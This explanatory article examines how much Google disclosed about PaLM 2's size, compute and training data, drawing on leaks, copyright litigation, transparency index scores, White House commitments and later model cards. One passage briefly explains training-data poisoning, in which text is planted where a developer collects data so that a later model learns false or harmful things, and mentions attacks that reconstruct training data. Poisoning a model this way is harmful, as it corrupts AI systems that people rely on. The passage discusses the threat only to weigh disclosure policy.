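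Google's *Gemini* report of December 2023 described the training of Gemini Ultra as a "significant increase in scale" over PaLM 2. Epoch AI estimates that Ultra took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly seven times its figure for PaLM 2, which would fit that description. But Epoch rates the Ultra estimate "Speculative" because it is based on benchmark scores and guesses about the hardware. Google's description would also be true if PaLM 2 had used half or twice the compute that the leak implies.

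The leaked figures have not been confirmed or corrected in three and a half years. They remain the best available, mainly because they fit everything Google has said and nobody has published alternatives.

### Court filings on the training data

A copyright case may eventually reveal more about PaLM 2's training data than about its size. Authors and artists sued Google in a California federal court in July 2023, alleging that it had copied their work to train its models without permission. In October 2025 their lawyers filed *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Class Certification* (2025), which asks the court to let the plaintiffs represent other copyright owners. The proposed class for books covers several Google models, including "ULM/PaLM 2", and has a subclass for books from pirate libraries. In the section on Google's datasets, one sentence begins by naming GLaM, LaMDA, PaLM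 and PaLM 2, but the rest of it is blacked out in the public version.

The plaintiffs' experts have seen some of the data. In a September 2025 scheduling filing, Google (2025) said the plaintiffs had picked 23 datasets to inspect. Google told them that four had no link to any model in the case and opened the other 19, about 1.5 petabytes in all. It also agreed, for the class-certification stage only, not to dispute that the plaintiffs' works were in its training data.

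That concession doesn't show that the works were in PaLM 2's data, because the case also covers Gemini and the image generator Imagen. Nobody can use the 1.5 petabytes Google opened to check the leaked token count either, because 3.6 trillion tokens, at roughly four bytes each, would take up only about 14 terabytes, or about 1% of that data.

The most specific public statement about training data is in a joint letter to the court dated 3 October 2025 (*In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, 2025). In it, Google said it had never trained any model in the case on seven public datasets, including Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and The Pile, a collection known to include pirated books. The plaintiffs replied that a Google employee, Li Xiao, had testified that his team acquired Common Crawl and three versions of another dataset, FineWeb, and made them available to Google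 DeepMind. Google answered that having a dataset available is different from training on it, and that Xiao had said he didn't know what DeepMind used. Google also indicated that it did train on an eighth dataset the plaintiffs had asked for, whose name is blacked out.

This denial is less informative about PaLM 2 than it looks. The paper introducing FineWeb came out in 2024, so PaLM 2, launched in May 2023, could not have been trained on that dataset. The letter's list of models includes PaLM and Bard but doesn't mention PaLM 2 by name. If Google meant the denial to cover PaLM 2, it rules out Common Crawl and The Pile as direct sources of the web documents and books mentioned in the technical report.

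No more documents are likely to come out of the case soon. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World reports in its running coverage, *In re Google Generative AI Litigation*, that Judge Eumi Lee paused the exchange of evidence in February 2026 until she decides whether to certify the class. She had not ruled by 19 October 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Both Google and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors'* (2026), and a hearing on textbook authors' request to join the case is set for 6 January 2027. Three publishers and the author Scott Turow sued Google separately in New York in July 2026, but their complaint, Hachette Book Group's *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), is about Gemini's training.

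## The dispute over how much Google should have disclosed

Google said little in public to justify withholding PaLM 2's size, training text and compute. CNBC's *Google's newest A.I. model uses nearly five times more text data* (2023), which first reported the leaked figures, gives Google's and OpenAI's reason as competition for users who might prefer a chatbot to a search engine. A Google spokesperson declined to comment to CNBC. Fuller versions of the argument come from reports of Google's publication policy, from OpenAI, and from answers Google gave Stanford researchers in 2025 about a later model.

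### The case for withholding

Google's research had already helped its rivals, including OpenAI, which built its GPT models on Google's Transformer. Google published several hundred AI studies after 2019, according to FOX Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, and some people at the company feared that this work had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT. In early 2023, Google began letting researchers share papers only after the company had had a chance to use the findings in products. FOX Business took this from a May 2023 Washington Post report, which relied on people familiar with the meeting where Google announced the change.

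That policy was reportedly about when Google published. The PaLM 2 report fits the policy because it came out together with the products, but Google also left a good deal out of the report. DeepMind later went further in the same direction, tightening its publication rules to keep its competitive edge, according to a Financial Times report that Márquez relays in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

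The other argument is that disclosure could enable misuse. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told The Verge that if AI will one day be extremely powerful, "it just does not make sense to open-source" it. He was defending OpenAI's secrecy, though open-sourcing a model means more than publishing facts about it. Google later made a narrower argument in the *Google Transparency Report*, a set of answers collected by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. The company wrote that detailed reporting on training data gives attackers "a roadmap". Its main worry was data poisoning, in which someone plants text where a developer is likely to collect it, so that the next model learns something false or harmful. Google also mentioned attacks on privacy, such as attempts to reconstruct the training data.

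FOX Business adds legal liability as a possible reason for withholding the training sources, since a list of them could help copyright owners sue. That explains why a company would withhold the list, but not how doing so would benefit the public.

### The case for disclosure

Some of the criticism came from inside Google. El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a senior scientist at Google Research, resigned in February 2023 over the company's lack of transparency, CNBC reported. PaLM 2 came out three months later, so El Mhamdi was objecting to Google's general practice.

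The most detailed case for disclosure came that October from Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. A foundation model is a large model, such as PaLM 2, on which companies build many products. Bommasani and colleagues argue that outsiders can't hold developers to account, repeat their research or regulate them well without knowing how they build and use such models. They draw a comparison with social media companies, which disclosed little about how they moderated posts and shared users' data, so the public learned of the harm afterwards. Their concerns about training data include copyright, privacy and the treatment of the workers who label it. They also want outside parties to test models for risks, because people may trust a model too much if its developer publishes only its strengths.

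In September 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2024) opened an inquiry into whether Google had met any duty it had to assess the privacy risks before using Europeans' personal data to develop PaLM 2.

### How well the arguments fit PaLM 2

Competition is a good reason to withhold the exact mixture of training tasks and the choice of text, because a rival could have copied both. It's a weaker reason to withhold the parameter count, because a rival who knew it could estimate what PaLM 2 cost to run but wouldn't have learned how to build a better model. After the leak, rivals had a figure for the parameter count anyway.

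Bommasani and colleagues answer the competition argument by pointing to what other companies publish. They scored ten developers on 100 kinds of disclosure and found that 82 of them had been made by at least one developer. They infer that more openness is unlikely to do a company serious damage. This argument is weaker for model size than for training data. Only Meta and Hugging Face got a point for model size, and both let anyone download their models and count the parameters, so neither had a secret to protect. Cohere, much like Google, sold access to a model that nobody could download, and it still disclosed how much training data it had used.

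The misuse argument applies to the sources of the training text but hardly at all to the totals. Knowing which websites Google collects would help someone who wanted to plant text on them. Because PaLM 2's training was over by the launch, a list published then could not have helped anyone poison that model, but it could have helped them poison a successor trained on fresh copies of the same sites. An attacker would have little obvious use for the number of parameters or tokens. Google's answers in 2025 fit this distinction. It gave security reasons for not naming its public datasets, but on the amount of data and the mix of languages it wrote only "We do not disclose this."

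The critics' arguments are also stronger for some of the missing facts than for others. Few outsiders could have afforded to rebuild PaLM 2 even with complete instructions. The missing numbers would have helped them interpret Google's results, for example by showing how much of the improvement over the first PaLM came from better methods and how much from extra compute. To check the published scores, they needed access to the version of the model that Google had tested, rather than knowledge of its size.

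Copyright and privacy questions depend on the sources of the training text. A court or regulator can examine those sources in confidence, as the plaintiffs' experts have done in the California case, which avoids most of the security risk. But confidential review does little to help a writer who has not sued find out whether Google used a particular book.

Safety testing depends mainly on access to the model and on the developer's own test results. Training compute matters because the EU applies stricter rules to models above a compute threshold, and without the figure, outsiders can't tell whether those rules cover a model near the threshold.

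### The Foundation Model Transparency Index of 2023

Bommasani and colleagues, from Stanford, MIT and Princeton, scored each developer on its most prominent model. Each of the 100 questions was worth one point, with no partial credit. They used only information the developers had made public by 15 September 2023. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed 85.2% of the time, and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then had two weeks to object.

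PaLM 2 received 40 points, which put Google fifth of ten.

| Model | How it was built (32 points) | The model itself (33 points) | Its use (35 points) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (Meta) | 14 | 22 | 18 | 54 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 7 | 20 | 21 | 48 |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 6 | 15 | 19 | 40 |
| Mean of all ten | 7.2 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 37 |

Google got no points for disclosing model size, data size, data sources or compute. Its six points for how it built PaLM 2 were for explaining how it curated and augmented the data, who owned the hardware, the stages of training, and which software and other components it used. It scored nothing on the seven questions about the people who prepare training data, such as what they earn and where they live.

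Google was much more open about what PaLM 2 could do. It earned four of the five points for capabilities, missing only the one for third-party evaluation. On risks it earned two of seven, both for testing unintentional harm, such as bias. It got no point for describing the model's risks or for having outsiders assess them. None of the ten developers got the point for testing how people might deliberately misuse a model.

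Most of these gaps were normal for the industry. No company disclosed its training compute precisely enough to earn a point, and only Hugging Face earned one for data sources. The seven developers whose models nobody could download averaged 9% of the points for disclosing how they built them, while Google earned 19%. OpenAI also scored zero for model size, data size, data sources and compute, so none of GPT-4's eight-point lead over PaLM 2 came from the details at the centre of the dispute. OpenAI gained most of that lead by saying more about GPT-4's risks and safeguards and by having outsiders test it.

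Google did not contest its scores. Eight of the other nine companies did, and gained an average of 1.25 points. A gain of that size would have left Google in fifth place, because fourth-place Stability AI had 47 points.

### What the 40 points measure

The total gives equal weight to very different disclosures. A developer got one point for saying what kind of input its model takes and one point for naming the sources of its training data. Bommasani and colleagues themselves call some of the questions about the model "very generous". All ten companies earned the points for stating the type of input and output, so two of PaLM 2's 40 points came from Google stating that the model takes in and produces text.

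Yes-or-no scoring also hides how much a company left out. Google got the point for describing PaLM 2's architecture, although its technical report gave only an outline. It got another, for reproducibility, because it described its capability tests well enough for outsiders to repeat them. That point did not require anyone to have repeated the tests successfully, and LMSYS Org, which ran the Chatbot Arena comparisons, could not reproduce several of the report's multilingual examples with the version that Google sold.

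For these reasons, the answers to individual questions are more useful than the rank. The difference between 40 and 48 could come from many minor disclosures, but a zero for data sources means that the developer did not adequately disclose them.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, ten weeks after the launch, Google and six other companies made a set of voluntary promises to the US government. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limits some of them to models more powerful overall than any released at the time, "including GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan" and, for images, DALL-E 2, so those promises did not cover PaLM 2.

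A company promised to publish a report on each significant new model above that line. The report would cover the safety tests, including tests for dangerous capabilities where publishing them was responsible, and the limitations that affect how people should use the model. It would also cover effects on fairness and bias and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

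The companies did not promise to publish parameter counts, training compute or data sources, so Google could have kept all of these secret even if the commitments had covered PaLM 2. The commitments address the concern about safety but not those about copyright and reproducibility.

### Google's disclosures after PaLM 2

The next index, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (2024), used the same 100 questions and reported a mean score of 58, up from 37. But this time companies wrote their own reports and could disclose new facts in them. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that companies did so on 16.6 questions on average, and attribute much of the improvement to these disclosures.

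In 2025 the mean fell back to 40.69. Google's score dropped six points, compared with 14 for OpenAI and 29 for Meta. Google finished in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. Wan and colleagues had rewritten many of the questions and made several harder, so a lower score does not necessarily mean that a company had become more secretive. Klyman, a lead author of both the 2023 and 2025 papers, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores.

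The new questions changed how Google scored on basic facts. In 2023 Google earned separate points for disclosing PaLM 2's input, output and architecture. The 2025 index combined these with model size and components in a single question, and Google got nothing for it, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports. Google didn't disclose size in either year, but in 2025 that omission lost it the whole point. On training data it earned 5 of 20 points, for disclosures such as how website owners can opt out of its data collection and how it uses text generated by other models.

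Google's timing drew more criticism than its scores. In spring 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a short document describing how a developer designed and tested a model. Fortune (2025) reported that this appeared to break the White House promises and similar ones Google made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google said on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming", but a week later it still had not published a card.

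The card that eventually appeared was six pages long. Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance, called its information on safety tests "meager", according to Fortune. Google called it "inaccurate" to suggest it had broken its commitments, and said a fuller technical report would follow with the final version of the model. The White House text sets no deadline for the reports, which supports Google on that point. But a safety report is much less useful to people who have already been using the model for weeks. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that British lawmakers also took up the delay and questioned whether Google had kept its public commitments.

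Google was quicker with Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November 2025 with a card dated the same month. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind said it was giving more information about training data and intended uses than in earlier cards. Google has since published cards regularly, and its public list, Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, includes one for Gemini 4 Argon, updated on 13 October 2026.

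Publishing more model cards has not always meant disclosing more information. For the design and training data of Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* refers readers to the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, which refers them to the card for Gemini 3 Pro.

### The European duty to describe training data

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training data. They must use a form that the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes as a "common minimal baseline". Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market, according to the Spanish government site datos.gob.es (2025). Google is unlikely to publish one for PaLM 2 because it retired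 the main text and chat models before the requirement took effect.

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models*, dated 2 July 2026, covers the Gemini 3 Pro family and contains some facts that Google never gave for PaLM 2. Google trains on data from users of its products, including their chats with the Gemini app, and on text and other material generated by its own models. It also uses private datasets from other parties on subjects such as mathematics and scientific reasoning.

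The summary names no dataset or website. In the space for a list of large public datasets, Google wrote that they come from "educational, government, legal, and research sectors", and it gave much the same answer in the space for the most important web domains. This is in one way less specific about written sources than its 2023 disclosure, which listed books and conversations among the kinds of text in PaLM 2's training data.

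The form gives readers only a rough idea of how much text a model was trained on, because it offers just three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The first PaLM's token count and the one leaked for PaLM 2 both fall in the middle range, so completed forms for the two models would not have shown that Google had increased the training text.
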